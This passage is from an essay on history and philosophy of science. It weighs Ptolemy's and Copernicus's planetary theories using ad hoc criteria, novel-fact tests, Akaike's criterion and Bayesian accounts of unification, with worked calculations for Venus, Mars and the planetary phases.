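A full system can also fit the data less well than its core allows. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model* measures the shortfall by re-tuning Ptolemy's model while leaving the Earth at rest. Let *p* be the Earth's distance from the deferent's centre and *q* the equant's distance on the other side, both as fractions of the deferent's radius. If *M* is the steadily growing angle at the equant and *T* the direction of the epicycle's centre as seen from the Earth, then to second order

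*T* = *M* + (*p* + *q*) sin *M* + ½*p*(*p* + *q*) sin 2*M*.

Kepler's motion has 2*e* in place of *p* + *q*, and 5/4 *e*² in place of ½*p*(*p* + *q*). Matching the first requires *p* + *q* = 2*e*. Matching the second as well requires *p* = 5/4 *e*, which leaves *q* = 3/4 *e*, so the distances are in the ratio 5 to 3. Ptolemy's equal distances match only the sin *M* term.

For Mars, the new ratio cuts the largest error in the direction of the epicycle's centre from nearly 9 arcminutes to about 2. It adds no circle, but it breaks Ptolemy's rule that the two distances are equal. Getting the full benefit would require changing the epicycle in the same way, since it represents the Earth's slightly off-centre orbit. Tycho later found the 5-to-3 ratio for Mars from observation.

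Some of Ptolemy's parameters could also be improved. In modern terms, his theory of the Sun gave the Earth's orbit an eccentricity of 0.0208, when the true value is 0.0167. His theory of Mercury implied 0.0500 for the same orbit, three times the true value. But his periods were excellent, and his ratios of deferent to epicycle imply planetary distances within about 4% of the true ones.

An astronomer could have made all these improvements with either the Earth or the Sun at rest, so the errors in the sixteenth-century tables do not show how accurate either core could become. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model* speculates that a better-tuned Ptolemaic system might have delayed Kepler's laws by a few decades. In that case, the theory with the false core would have kept its good record longer.

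### Which assumptions were ad hoc

Critics often call a fitted assumption ad hoc, and epicycles have become the stock example. Philosophers disagree about what "ad hoc" means. The equant and Copernicus's small epicycles are a useful test of their definitions because the two devices produce nearly the same motion.

The philosopher Karl Popper called an assumption ad hoc if one could not test it independently of the observation that had prompted it. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, describes this as a lack of extra testable content. By this standard the equant is not ad hoc. Once three oppositions have fixed its size and direction, it predicts the planet's place on every other night. It also affects the planet's distance, and so the predicted width of the backward loops in different parts of the zodiac. The small epicycles have much the same consequences, so they are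 not ad hoc either.

Popper's definition of "ad hoc" does not always match how scientists use the term. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that moving bodies shrink slightly, to explain why an 1887 experiment had found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light. Einstein called such explanations ad hoc. But Schindler points out in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that the proposal had a testable consequence of its own, which a later experiment refuted.

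Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, used "ad hoc" for three different faults in an assumption: it leads to no new predictions, it leads to predictions that observation does not confirm, or it does not fit the plan by which a research programme (a series of theories with the same core) develops. The equant led to new predictions, and observation roughly confirmed them. But, as Copernicus complained, it broke the rule of uniform circular motion, so it had the third fault.

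The small epicycles kept the rule, but they predicted almost nothing that the equant didn't, since the main difference was in distances that nobody could yet measure. An astronomer who already had the equant could therefore have objected that the epicycles made no new predictions.

By Jarrett Leplin's 1975 definition, an assumption is ad hoc only if it meets all of a dozen conditions. One is that nothing supports the assumption except the observation that prompted it. Later planetary positions support both the equant and the small epicycles, so neither is ad hoc by this definition. Another condition is that the theory faces further problems connected with the same observation. Schindler objects that this condition makes the definition useless for a theory with only one known problem.

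By Schindler's own definition, an assumption introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it rather than its denial. It remains ad hoc even if further observations support it. The equant is ad hoc in this sense, because neither a resting Earth nor the physics of the time gave any reason for uniform motion about an empty off-centre point. Schindler allows for differences of degree, and the small epicycles are a little less ad hoc. The belief in uniform circular motion was a reason to use circles of some kind, but not to give the epicycles that particular size or make them turn twice in each orbit.

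So two devices that move Mars in almost the same way can be judged differently, depending on the definition of "ad hoc". *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) concludes that the term is unhelpful, because scientists apply it according to their individual aesthetic sense. Schindler replies that if being ad hoc were no fault, scientists could patch any theory at will and would have no rational way to choose between theories.

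Without using the label, one can still ask Schindler's question of whether anything except the data gave a reason for each assumption. The answer is much the same for the equant and the small epicycles, so they do little to distinguish the two theories. The answer is different for the Sun's yearly motion in every planet's model. Schindler's example is Ptolemy's rule that the epicycle centres of Mercury and Venus stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Ptolemy had no reason for this rule except that it fitted the data, whereas in Copernicus's theory the two planets stay near the Sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's.

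## Finding out what follows from the core idea alone

The Sun's yearly motion appears in Ptolemy's model of every planet, and only Copernicus's core idea explains it. But astronomers had known this pattern for more than a thousand years when Copernicus wrote, so it could hardly count as a prediction. Lakatos and Zahar (1975), in *Why did Copernicus's research programme supersede Ptolemy's?*, argued that such old facts nonetheless supported his theory from the day he published it. If they were right, an astronomer of 1543 had good evidence for the new theory without waiting for better tables or the telescope.

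### Old facts as new evidence

Lakatos at first counted a research programme as successful only if it predicted something that nobody had yet observed. By that standard Copernicus's theory had no success for 67 years, until Galileo saw in 1610 that Venus has phases like the Moon's. As Carrier explains, the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed instead that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory's author had set out to solve. His main example was the orbit of Mercury, which slowly turns in a way that Newton's theory of gravitation could not fully explain. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it in 1915. Zahar thought this was strong evidence for the theory because, in his view, Einstein had not designed it to explain Mercury's orbit.

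Lakatos and Zahar applied this standard to plain circles round the Sun. Several well-known facts follow from these circles, including the planets' backward movements and the limited angle between Venus and the Sun. Ptolemy could reproduce these facts too, but only by choosing his circles to fit them.

To show how much such facts were worth, they imagined that clouds over Poland had kept everyone there from seeing planets move backward. One astronomer proposes plain circles round the Sun, and another plain circles round the Earth. Then records of the backward movements arrive from the Mediterranean. They dramatically confirm the first theory and refute the second, whose author has to add epicycles.

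### Objections from the real history

The philosopher Neil Thomason rejected this argument in 1992. He objected that the clouds are imaginary, while Zahar's standard depends on what a theory's author really knew and wanted. Copernicus knew about the backward movements and certainly meant to explain them, so by Zahar's standard they could not count in his favour. Thomason also argued that Lakatos and Zahar had in effect compared Copernicus with Eudoxus, a Greek astronomer of the fourth century BC, when they should have compared him with Ptolemy. He added that they had ignored Tycho Brahe and had not looked for facts that were novel for a theory with the Earth at rest.

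When Venus moves backward, it covers a longer stretch of sky than Mercury does, and Mars covers a longer stretch than Jupiter or Saturn. Thomason did accept these differences as novel facts in Copernicus's favor, because they had not seemed related to how the planets are arranged.

In 1974 the philosopher Alan Musgrave pointed out a more general weakness in Zahar's standard. If two scientists arrive at the same theory from different problems, the same fact can support the theory in one case but not in the other, which is hard to accept.

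Another critic, Pine, extends the imaginary story in *Lakatos, Parameter Determination, and the End of Infallibilism*. He adds an observer like Tycho, who hears of the backward movements but has also spent six months looking for stellar parallax, the yearly shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth should cause. The observer finds none, as a resting Earth implies, so each theory has a novel fact in its favor. Pine also doubts that astronomers of the time agreed on how much it mattered for a theory to determine its own numbers. Physicists today are unhappy that their Standard Model of particles leaves 18 numbers to be measured, but most astronomers of the generation after Copernicus did not mention the links he had found between the planets.

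Pine's point is about what persuaded people in the sixteenth century, but evidence can be good without persuading anyone. Thomason's objection is harder to answer because it uses Zahar's own standard to argue against Zahar's conclusion.

### A test that ignores the author's intentions

The philosopher Vincenzo Crupi tried to rescue the argument in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes*, a volume edited by Frigg, Alexander and colleagues (2025). His test makes no mention of what a scientist knew or wanted. A fact *F* strongly supports a theory *T* if it meets three conditions:

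- *F* follows from *T* together with some other observations, *E*.
- *F* does not follow from *T* alone.
- *E* and *F* are logically independent.

The theory must therefore connect two observations, neither of which would lead us to expect the other without it. Crupi compares this to the routine statistical check of fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. It doesn't matter if all the data are old.

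The test applies to cores, so Crupi had to spell out the core of each theory. Copernicus's core includes the claims that the stars are at rest, that the Moon circles the Earth, and that planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. Ptolemy's includes the claims that each planet moves by some combination of a few circular motions and that the bodies are ordered by how fast they move with the daily rotation of the sky.

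Crupi then lists nine facts that every astronomer of the time knew. Each follows from Copernicus's core combined with other observations, but he argues that none follows from Ptolemy's core in the same way.

| Known fact | Observations to add to Copernicus's core |
|---|---|
| All five planets sometimes move backward | That they are planets |
| Mercury and Venus never reach opposition | They pass the Sun at intervals of less than a year |
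| Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always move backward at opposition | Each is sometimes 90° from the Sun |
| Mercury moves backward more often than Venus | Mercury's conjunctions are more frequent |
| Mercury's conjunctions are more frequent than Venus's | Mercury moves backward more often, and neither planet reaches opposition |
| Saturn moves backward more often than Jupiter, and Jupiter more often than Mars | Their conjunctions are more frequent in the same order |
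| Saturn's conjunctions are more frequent than Jupiter's, and Jupiter's than Mars's | They move backward more often in the same order, and all reach opposition |
| Venus's backward arc is longer than Mercury's | Intervals between conjunctions, and angles from the Sun |
| Mars's backward arc is longer than Jupiter's, and Jupiter's than Saturn's | The same kinds of measurement |

### Why Venus stays near the Sun

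Suppose an astronomer knows only that Venus passes the Sun about every 292 days on average, and wants to work out from Copernicus's core idea whether Venus can ever appear opposite the Sun.

A planet outside the Earth's orbit takes more than a year to go round the Sun. After exactly one year the Earth is back where it started, but the planet has moved on, so the Earth must travel further to line up with it and the Sun again. The conjunctions of an outer planet are therefore more than a year apart on average. Those of Venus are less than a year apart, so Venus must be inside the Earth's orbit.

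Seen from the Earth, a circle that lies inside the Earth's orbit takes up a limited part of the sky on either side of the Sun. Venus appears farthest from the Sun when the line of sight just touches its circle, and even then the angle between Venus and the Sun is less than 90°. Venus can therefore never reach opposition, which would require an angle of 180°. This derivation doesn't rely on any observation of how far Venus strays from the Sun.

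That angle also gives Venus's distance from the Sun relative to the Earth's. When the angle is greatest, about 46°, the line of sight to Venus meets the radius of its orbit at a right angle. The Earth, the Sun and Venus then form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the Earth's distance from the Sun. If that distance is 1, Venus's distance from the Sun is sin 46° = 0.72.

Ptolemy's core would let Venus appear opposite the Sun, so he needed his separate rule about its epicycle.

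### Why Mars moves backward at opposition

Mars can sometimes be seen 90° from the Sun, which would be impossible if its orbit were inside the Earth's. So its orbit is outside the Earth's, and according to the core idea, Mars takes longer to go round the Sun. If the Earth also moves faster along its orbit, it overtakes Mars at opposition, and Mars seems to move backward.

Crupi says that the core implies this as soon as one knows that Mars is a planet. That does not quite follow. A longer period does not guarantee a lower speed, because an outer planet also has farther to travel. If Mars kept its period of 1.88 years but were three times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, it would move 1.6 times as fast as the Earth and would never seem to move backward.

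So one needs the size of the orbit, which comes from a different observation. Mars takes on average about 106 days to go from opposition to an angle of 90° from the Sun. Because the Earth gains a full lap on Mars in 780 days, it gains 106/780 × 360° = 48.9° in that time. The Earth, the Sun and Mars then form a right triangle, with the right angle at the Earth and an angle of 48.9° at the Sun. Mars is therefore 1/cos 48.9° = 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Its speed is 1.52/1.88 = 0.81 of the Earth's, so the Earth does overtake it and Mars must appear to move backward at opposition. This derivation still passes Crupi's test, though it needs more observations than he lists.

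The same check works for Venus. Its distance from the Sun is 0.72 times the Earth's and its period is 0.62 years, so it moves at about 1.17 times the Earth's speed and overtakes the Earth.

### Periods, distances and the length of the backward arcs

The period of Mars in that calculation came from the interval between oppositions. In one day, the Earth covers 1/365.25 of its orbit and an outer planet covers 1/*P* of its own, where *P* is its period in days. If the Earth gains one lap in *S* days, then

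1/*P* = 1/365.25 − 1/*S*.

For Mars, *S* is 780 days, so 1/*P* = 0.002738 − 0.001282 = 0.001456, and *P* is about 687 days. The equation gives 11.8 years for Jupiter and 29.6 years for Saturn. Adding half a day to Saturn's 378-day interval would shorten its calculated period by about a year.

| Planet | Days between oppositions | Period | Distance (Earth = 1) | Length of backward arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
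| Mars | 780 | 687 days | 1.52 | 16° |
| Jupiter | 399 | 11.8 years | 5.2 | 10° |
| Saturn | 378 | 29.6 years | 9.5 | 7° |

The last column follows from the period and the distance, with plain circles and no further fitting, and it agrees with the averages astronomers observe. The arcs shrink with distance because they reflect the Earth's motion, which changes the direction of a more distant object less. Thomason accepted these facts as novel.

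Saturn, the slowest planet, reaches opposition and moves backward most often. This seems odd at first, but it follows from Copernicus's theory. Saturn hardly moves along its orbit in a year, so the Earth catches up with it after little more than one circuit. Mars moves much farther in that time, so the Earth needs more than two circuits to catch up with it.

The periods themselves don't count as a success for Copernicus, because an astronomer who thinks the Earth is at rest can use the same equation. It only counts how often the Sun laps a planet in the sky. Jones and Duke, in *Ptolemy's Planetary Mean Motions Revisited*, describe the form the equation took in Ptolemy's tables. Ptolemy gave each planet one rate for the centre of its epicycle and another for its motion round the epicycle. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn the two rates add up to the Sun's, though the core idea of his theory gave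 no reason why they should.

The distances give Copernicus a stronger argument. Astronomers find the planets' periods by counting days and their distances by measuring angles, but both put the planets in the same order. Mercury goes round the Sun in 88 days at 0.39 of the Earth's distance, Venus in 225 days at 0.72, and the pattern continues out to Saturn. Lakatos and Zahar pointed out that Ptolemy's theory has no such agreement. Mercury, Venus and the Sun all take a year on average to go round the Earth, although he put them at very different distances.

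### How many facts are there?

Some of the nine facts overlap as evidence. Crupi derives the frequency of the backward movements from the frequency of the conjunctions, and then does the reverse. By his own account, the connection between two observations supports the theory, and this connection is the same in both directions. The two derivations should therefore count once, which removes one fact for the inner planets and one for the outer.

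The facts also overlap because one can imply another. If Mars, Jupiter and Saturn move backward at every opposition and at no other time, it follows without any theory that they move backward as often as they reach opposition. Giving Copernicus separate credit for the timing and the frequency would therefore count the same success twice.

Perhaps four connections remain: the planets reverse at all, Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun, each reversal comes when the planet lines up with the Earth and the Sun, and the lengths of the reversal arcs fit the planets' distances. That is still a lot to get from one idea, and the connections hold for five planets with different periods and distances.

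### What Ptolemy's theory could derive

Ptolemy had his own method for working out the planets' distances, which he set out in a later work, the *Planetary Hypotheses*. He assumed an order for the planets and supposed that each one's region began exactly where the last one's ended, because he thought nature contained no useless empty space. Lakatos and Zahar, however, counted the distances as something that Copernicus's theory provided and Ptolemy's did not.

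Ptolemy started with the Moon, whose greatest distance he had put at 64 times the Earth's radius. He took this as Mercury's least distance. In his model of Mercury, the greatest distance was 88/34 of the least, which gives 166 Earth radii. He took that as Venus's least distance, and a ratio of 104 to 16 gave a greatest distance of 1,079. The Sun came next, so its least distance should also have been 1,079. Ptolemy had separately calculated that distance from eclipses and got 1,160, only about 7% more.

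Ptolemy could get distances in units of the Earth's size, while Copernicus's core idea gives only their ratios to the Sun's distance. Christian Carman, a historian and philosopher of astronomy, notes that Ptolemy's two values for the Sun's distance agree so well that most historians suspect he adjusted or selected his data, so the agreement may be weaker evidence for his system than it seems. Both values are also far too small, since the Sun is about 23,500 Earth radii away.

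Lakatos and Zahar dismissed the closely packed regions as ad hoc. That seems unfair, because Ptolemy had a reason for them besides wanting distances. The objection to them is that they are an extra assumption, for which nobody found independent evidence for more than a thousand years. Under this assumption, Mars is on average about 4.2 times as far away as the Sun. Copernicus needed no such assumption to find that the orbit of Mars is 1.52 times the size of the Earth's.

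The idea of a resting Earth can also get strong support by Crupi's test. He takes his example from Carman and Díez (2015), who argue in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that Ptolemy's theory made several successful ones. Mars shines by reflected sunlight and is sometimes at opposition. Together with either core idea, these facts imply that Mars should look slightly less than full before opposition, full at opposition, and slightly less than full again afterwards. Nobody could see this without a telescope, so Ptolemy can't have fitted his theory to it.

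Both cores imply the same sequence, so the sequence can't help us choose between them, but the amount of shadow could have. When Mars is 90° from the Sun, Copernicus's distances leave about 12% of its disc dark, while the distances from Ptolemy's packed regions leave only about 2%.

The brightness of Mars is another example. The path of the planet's backward loops fits an epicycle that turns in either direction, and Ptolemy chose the direction from the way the planet's speed changes. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, point out that this choice also makes Mars closest to Earth, and so brightest, at opposition. They argue from historical records that Ptolemy had not used the brightness to build the model.

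Ptolemy's off-centre deferent also makes some oppositions closer than others, and Mars should be brighter at those. Díez and colleagues consider this the safer example because they believe nobody could have seen the difference with the naked eye. That is doubtful, since Mars is more than four times as bright at its closest oppositions as at its most distant, although an observer would have to remember its brightness for years to compare them.

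### True conclusions from false premises

Christopher Clavius, a Jesuit astronomer who held that the Earth is at rest, objected to the whole argument. He wrote in 1581 that Copernicus's success was "not at all surprising", because Copernicus already knew from Ptolemy's circles when and where the planets would appear and was clever enough to find another arrangement that gave the same results. Anyone who knows a true conclusion can invent false premises that lead to it. For example, "every whale is a fish" and "every fish is warm-blooded" are both false, but together they imply that every whale is warm-blooded, which is true. Clavius concluded only that Ptolemy's arrangement was not absolutely certain.

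Kepler answered this kind of objection in the first chapter of his *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596). He denied that Copernicus's results were accidental like the conclusion about whales. He wrote that someone who puts the Sun at the centre can argue backward and forward and "infer one phenomenon from another". Crupi takes this as an early statement of his own test. Crupi agrees with Clavius that an ingenious astronomer can always make a theory fit known facts, but thinks Clavius was wrong to believe that ingenuity alone would produce a core that connects those facts with one another.

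The false premises in the whale example give the right answer about whales, but they also imply that trout are warm-blooded. Clavius's trick works for a conclusion chosen in advance but usually fails for others. Copernicus's core idea, by contrast, gave the right answer for the frequency of Saturn's backward movements, the length of Jupiter's and the limits on Venus, without being adjusted for each case.

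Even so, Kepler's answer doesn't prove that the premises are true. It makes it less likely that false premises gave the right results by luck, but it doesn't rule out a rival theory with different premises that allows exactly the same inferences.

### Does the choice of core decide the result?

Much of Copernicus's advantage comes from comparing the core ideas of the two theories rather than the full systems. Crupi agrees that astronomers around 1600 practically couldn't tell the full systems apart by observation. Neither full system gets strong support from his test, because each already contains all its fitted numbers, so every fact follows from it directly rather than through a connection with other observations.

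Copernicus would gain little from the nine facts by Carrier's own standard, which requires a hypothesis to explain at least one further independent fact that the rival theory gets wrong or does not cover. Ptolemy's full system got all nine right.

How much Ptolemy's core includes matters just as much. Crupi includes only the claim that each planet moves by "a combination of (few) circular motions", and almost nothing follows from that. A defender of Ptolemy could ask for a more specific core.

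| Core with the Earth at rest | What it can connect |
|---|---|
| A few circular motions for each planet | None of the nine facts |
| One deferent and one epicycle for each planet | The length of the backward arcs with other measured positions, and the brightness of Mars with its changes of speed |
| The same, with one of each planet's circles copying the Sun's yearly motion | All nine, if the circles follow the same order of speeds as in Copernicus's theory |

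With the last of these cores, the simplified theories have the same geometry, so Copernicus's advantage disappears. His critics can therefore say that he wins only because Crupi left the most useful part of Ptolemy's theory out of its core.

Whether that part belongs in the core depends on whether anything besides the data supports it. Crupi admits that a purely logical test lets in trivial cases, such as a theory that includes "if *E*, then *F*". Ptolemy's link with the Sun comes close to this, since a resting Earth gave no reason for it, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the core. There is a better case for including the deferent and the epicycle, because Ptolemy's astronomy could hardly do without them. If they are included, Ptolemy deserves some of the credit for the arcs, but the timing of the backward movements and the limits on Mercury and Venus still favour Copernicus.

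The derivations for Venus and Mars both also used a claim beyond Copernicus's core idea, that more distant planets take longer to complete their orbits. But Copernicus did not have to infer this from the facts he was explaining, because astronomers who held that the Earth was at rest had long accepted the same principle.

Even the claim that the planets circle the Sun is separate from the claim that the Earth does. This may matter for an awkward question Crupi raises about his own argument. Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun in the third century BC, when astronomers already knew all nine facts. If those facts support the theory so strongly, why did hardly anyone accept it? Crupi prefers the answer of the historian Lucio Russo, who argues, against most historians, that Greek astronomers did take up the theory and that their work was later lost.

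Carman has suggested instead that in Aristarchus's theory the Earth circled the Sun but the other planets did not. The theory would then have implied none of the connections. Viktor Blåsjö replies at Intellectual Mathematics that Aristarchus would have had no reason to write a treatise on a theory with only disadvantages. Whoever is right, the derivations work only if the planets circle the Sun. They depend only on how the Earth and the Sun move relative to each other, so it doesn't matter which of the two is at rest.

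## Weighing closeness of fit against freedom to adjust

A theory with more adjustable parameters can usually match known observations more closely than one with fewer, whether or not its core is true. To compare two theories fairly, one must therefore decide how much worse the theory with fewer parameters may fit. Statisticians mainly do this either by estimating how well each theory will predict new observations or by calculating how probable each theory made the known observations before anyone fitted its parameters.

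### Overfitting

Suppose a planet is ahead of its place in the tables by 10 arcminutes after one year, 20 after two and 30 after three. An astronomer measures the gap each year with an error of 2 arcminutes and records 12, 18 and 32. The best straight line misses these measurements by up to 2.7 arcminutes, while a parabola, which has one more adjustable number, passes through all three. But after six years the true gap is 60 arcminutes, and the line gives 61 while the parabola gives 122.

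The parabola does worse because its extra freedom went into matching the astronomer's errors. Statisticians call this overfitting. Ptolemy's method could overfit on a small scale, because any error in his three oppositions of Mars passed straight into his parameters.

### Akaike's criterion

In the 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to account for overfitting. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober applied it to the choice between scientific theories. *Simplicity in Model Selection* describes this as quite a revelation to philosophers, who had thought that judging simplicity took rare insight and could not follow a mechanical rule.

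The criterion starts from a theory's likelihood, which is the probability that the theory gives to the actual observations when its parameters have their best-fitting values. Likelihoods are usually tiny, so statisticians take their natural logarithms. These are then negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. The rule is

estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters.

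A theory loses one point for each parameter to correct for fitting that parameter to the old data. On average, the fitted value matches the old data half a point better than the ideal value would, and new data half a point worse. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by one point per parameter.

Here is an invented example.

| | Log-likelihood | Adjustable parameters | Score |
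|---|---|---|---|
| Old theory | −100 | 12 | −112 |
| New theory | −104 | 5 | −109 |
| New theory, if it fitted worse | −110 | 5 | −115 |

The new theory has seven fewer parameters, so its log-likelihood can be up to seven points lower than the old theory's before it loses. With a log-likelihood of −104 it still wins, although the old theory makes the observations about 55 times as probable, but with −110 it loses.

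More data can reverse the result. With ten times as many observations and the same average fit, the log-likelihoods would be −1,000 for the old theory and −1,040 for the new one. The penalties would still be 12 and 5, so the old theory would score better, at −1,012 against −1,045. Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, points out that on Forster and Sober's account, simplicity matters less as observations become more numerous or more precise.

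This makes the criterion a poor guide to a theory that nobody has yet worked out. With plain circles round the Sun, Mars can be 30° from its predicted place. If observing errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 10 arcminutes, that is 180 times the typical error, and a single observation that far off adds a penalty of 180²/2 = 16,200 points. No reduction in the number of parameters could make up for that. The penalty correctly reflects how badly plain circles predict, but it is no evidence against a moving Earth.

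### What the criterion takes for granted

The penalty of one point per parameter is right only if there are many observations for each parameter, their errors are independent, and the new observations come from the same circumstances as the old. The parameters' fitted values must also scatter roughly in a bell curve around the ideal ones. If the invented example had only 30 observations, a common correction for small samples would raise the old theory's penalty from 12 points to about 21, and the new theory's from 5 to about 6. The new theory would then score better even with a log-likelihood of −110.

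Planetary tables break some of these conditions, because their errors on neighbouring nights are not independent and astronomers went on using them for centuries.

A theory needs no penalty for its adjustable parts when it is tested on observations that nobody used to fit it. Tycho compared tables whose numbers were already fixed, so his notebooks show directly how accurately the tables predicted.

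A deeper objection is that someone can choose the family of models after seeing the data. Suppose a defender of the old theory fits its 12 parameters and then announces a "new" theory in which those 12 values are laws of nature. The new theory has the same log-likelihood of −100 but no adjustable parameters, so it scores −100, higher than both rival theories. The usual answer is that the criterion works only for families chosen without looking at the data. That is reasonable, but it means we still have to find out how the theory reached its present form.

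Ptolemy's link with the Sun raises this problem. His theory loses ten points if the rates and starting directions of the five yearly motions are adjustable, but none if the link is a law of the theory. The criterion gives no way to decide which count is right.

### Averaging over what a theory allowed

The other method treats probability as a measure of how strongly one believes something. Trotta (2008) explains in *Bayes in the sky* that this lets one give a probability to a single uncertain claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, as well as to repeatable events. One can therefore also give a probability to the claim that the Earth moves.

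The probability one gives a theory before considering the observations is its prior. A rule called Bayes' theorem shows how the observations should change the odds between two theories:

new odds = old odds × (marginal likelihood of one theory ÷ marginal likelihood of the other).

A theory's marginal likelihood is the probability it gave to the observations before anyone fitted its parameters. If *D* is the observations, *T* the theory and *θ* its parameters, then

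*p*(*D* | *T*) = ∫ *p*(*D* | *θ*, *T*) *p*(*θ* | *T*) d*θ*.

To calculate it, one works out how probable the observations would be under each possible set of parameter values, then averages the results, giving more weight to values that seemed more plausible beforehand. Akaike's criterion uses only the best-fitting values, but this average also includes the values that fit badly. A theory that would have allowed almost any observations must divide its probability among them all, so it gives little to the ones astronomers actually made.

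### Five planets in step with the Sun

Each of Ptolemy's five planets has one circular motion that takes a year. The phase of that motion is the direction in which the circle's radius points on a given date. With the Earth at rest, the phase could be anything from 0° to 360°, even if the period is fixed at a year. But all five phases match the direction of the mean Sun.

If every phase was equally likely and a match means a difference of at most 5° either way, the matching range covers 10° out of 360°, so each planet had a 1 in 36 chance of matching. If the five phases were also independent, the chance that all would match was 1 in 36⁵, or 1 in 60,466,176.

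In Copernicus's theory, the yearly motion in every planet's model is the Earth's own, so the probability that all five match is 1. On these assumptions, the matches multiply the odds in favour of the core of his theory by about 60 million.

The other parameters hardly affect the result. Under both theories, astronomers have to measure the planets' periods, the relative sizes of the circles and the off-centre shifts. If the same values seemed plausible in both, these parameters lower both marginal likelihoods by the same factor.

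Akaike's criterion would subtract only five points for the five phases, equivalent to a factor of about 150. The Bayesian penalty is equivalent to 18 points, and it grows as the phases match more closely. If all five matched to within 1°, the Bayesian penalty would be a factor of about 190 billion.

### Adding the link by hand

A defender of Ptolemy can reply that his theory did include the link with the Sun. If that link is a rule of the theory, the theory also gives the five matches a probability of 1.

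But adding the rule to Ptolemy's core gives a theory with a lower prior probability. Before anyone measured the phases, a resting Earth gave no more reason to expect this rule than one that fixed the five phases at any other values. Dividing each circle into 36 ranges of 10° gives 36⁵, or about 60 million, possible rules. If all are equally plausible, Ptolemy's core with the rule that the phases follow the Sun has only one sixty-millionth of the prior probability of the core alone. The table gives the two cores equal priors.

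| Theory | Prior | Probability of the five matches | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus's core | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ptolemy's core, phases open | 1/2 | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Ptolemy's core with the link added | 1 in 120 million | 1 | 1 in 120 million |

Adding the link improves the fit by a factor of 60 million and lowers the prior by the same factor, so Ptolemy gains nothing.

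Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, gives a simpler example. Two records of ten coin tosses both read HHHTTHTHHT. They may report the same ten tosses, or separate tosses of two fair coins. The agreement favours a single series of tosses by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone who believes there were two coins can add the assumption that their results happened to agree. The two-coin hypothesis then fits the records as well as a single series does, but the added assumption makes its prior probability 1,024 times lower.

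### Myrvold's account of unification

Myrvold's 2003 paper applies the same reasoning to theories that unify separate phenomena. He measures how much two facts, *p* and *q*, tell us about each other by

*I*(*p*, *q*) = log₂ [Pr(*p* and *q*) / (Pr(*p*) × Pr(*q*))].

The result, in bits, is zero if the facts are independent and positive if learning one makes the other more probable. A theory unifies two facts to the extent that assuming the theory increases this number.

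Bayes' theorem implies that the support two facts, *p* and *q*, together give a theory is the support from *p*, plus the support from *q*, plus the degree to which the theory unifies them. Support here means the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence raises the theory's probability.

Myrvold's example is Mars, which goes round the zodiac in 1.88 years and moves backward near opposition, once every 2.14 years. On Copernicus's core, each of these facts implies the other. Ptolemy's core without the link allows any number of backward movements between oppositions, because the epicycle can turn at any speed. Suppose the timing of the backward movements had a prior probability of 1 in 100 on either core. The two facts then share log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information on Copernicus's core and none on Ptolemy's. Together they shift the odds toward Copernicus's core by a factor of 100, although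 neither fact favours either core by itself.

The phases work in the same way. Any single phase fits both cores equally well, but given Copernicus's core, we can work out all five from the direction of the Sun. That information amounts to 5 × log₂ 36, or 25.8 bits, which is equivalent to the earlier factor of 60 million. Crupi's test also checks for connections between observations, but Myrvold's measure quantifies them.

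Myrvold argues that the connections between the planets' motions are evidence for Copernicus's system, even for someone who doubts that nature is simple. Kuhn had concluded that the initial choice between the two systems could only be a matter of taste, which Myrvold calls premature. Copernicus's pupil Rheticus did appeal to simplicity, arguing that God, like a good clockmaker, would leave out any superfluous wheel.

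### Does explanation deserve extra credit?

The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2004 that a theory gains more support when it explains the facts it connects. He compared Einstein's hypothesis that light consists of separate quanta with the hypothesis that light has no quanta but, by coincidence, behaves as if it did. Both connect the same observations, but Lange held that Einstein took those observations to support real quanta more strongly. Similarly, Copernicus's theory explains why the planets keep in step with the Sun, while Ptolemy's includes this only as an added rule.

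Myrvold replies that how much the evidence raises a theory's probability is different from how probable the theory ends up. The coincidence hypothesis gains just as much from the evidence, but it starts with a much lower probability. By the same reasoning, the low prior probability of Ptolemy's added rule already reflects the coincidence, so giving Copernicus's explanation extra credit would count the coincidence twice.

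A single explanation for two facts is not always more probable than two separate ones. Suppose one disease causes two symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. If the single disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and the other two independently affect 1 in 100 each, a patient with both symptoms is as likely to have the pair as the single disease, provided the pair is as likely to produce both symptoms as the single disease is.

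Forster, in *Discussion: Unification and Predictive Accuracy*, accepts that Myrvold has captured an important feature of unified theories, but argues that their merit is better understood as predictive accuracy than as Bayesian support. Lange, in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, later argues against one common way of fitting explanation into Bayesian reasoning. Another proposal is to give explanatory theories a higher prior probability. Myrvold doubts that this works as a general rule, because there can be good reasons to find a theory implausible however much it would explain. Ptolemy, for example, had physical reasons to think the Earth does not turn.

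Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, argue that finding a unified theory at all can be evidence. Let *u* be the prior probability that the right theory is a unified one, and *s* the chance that some unified theory would fit the known data even if the right theory were not unified. Once scientists find a unified theory that fits, the probability that the right theory is unified rises to

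*u* / [*u* + (1 − *u*)*s*].

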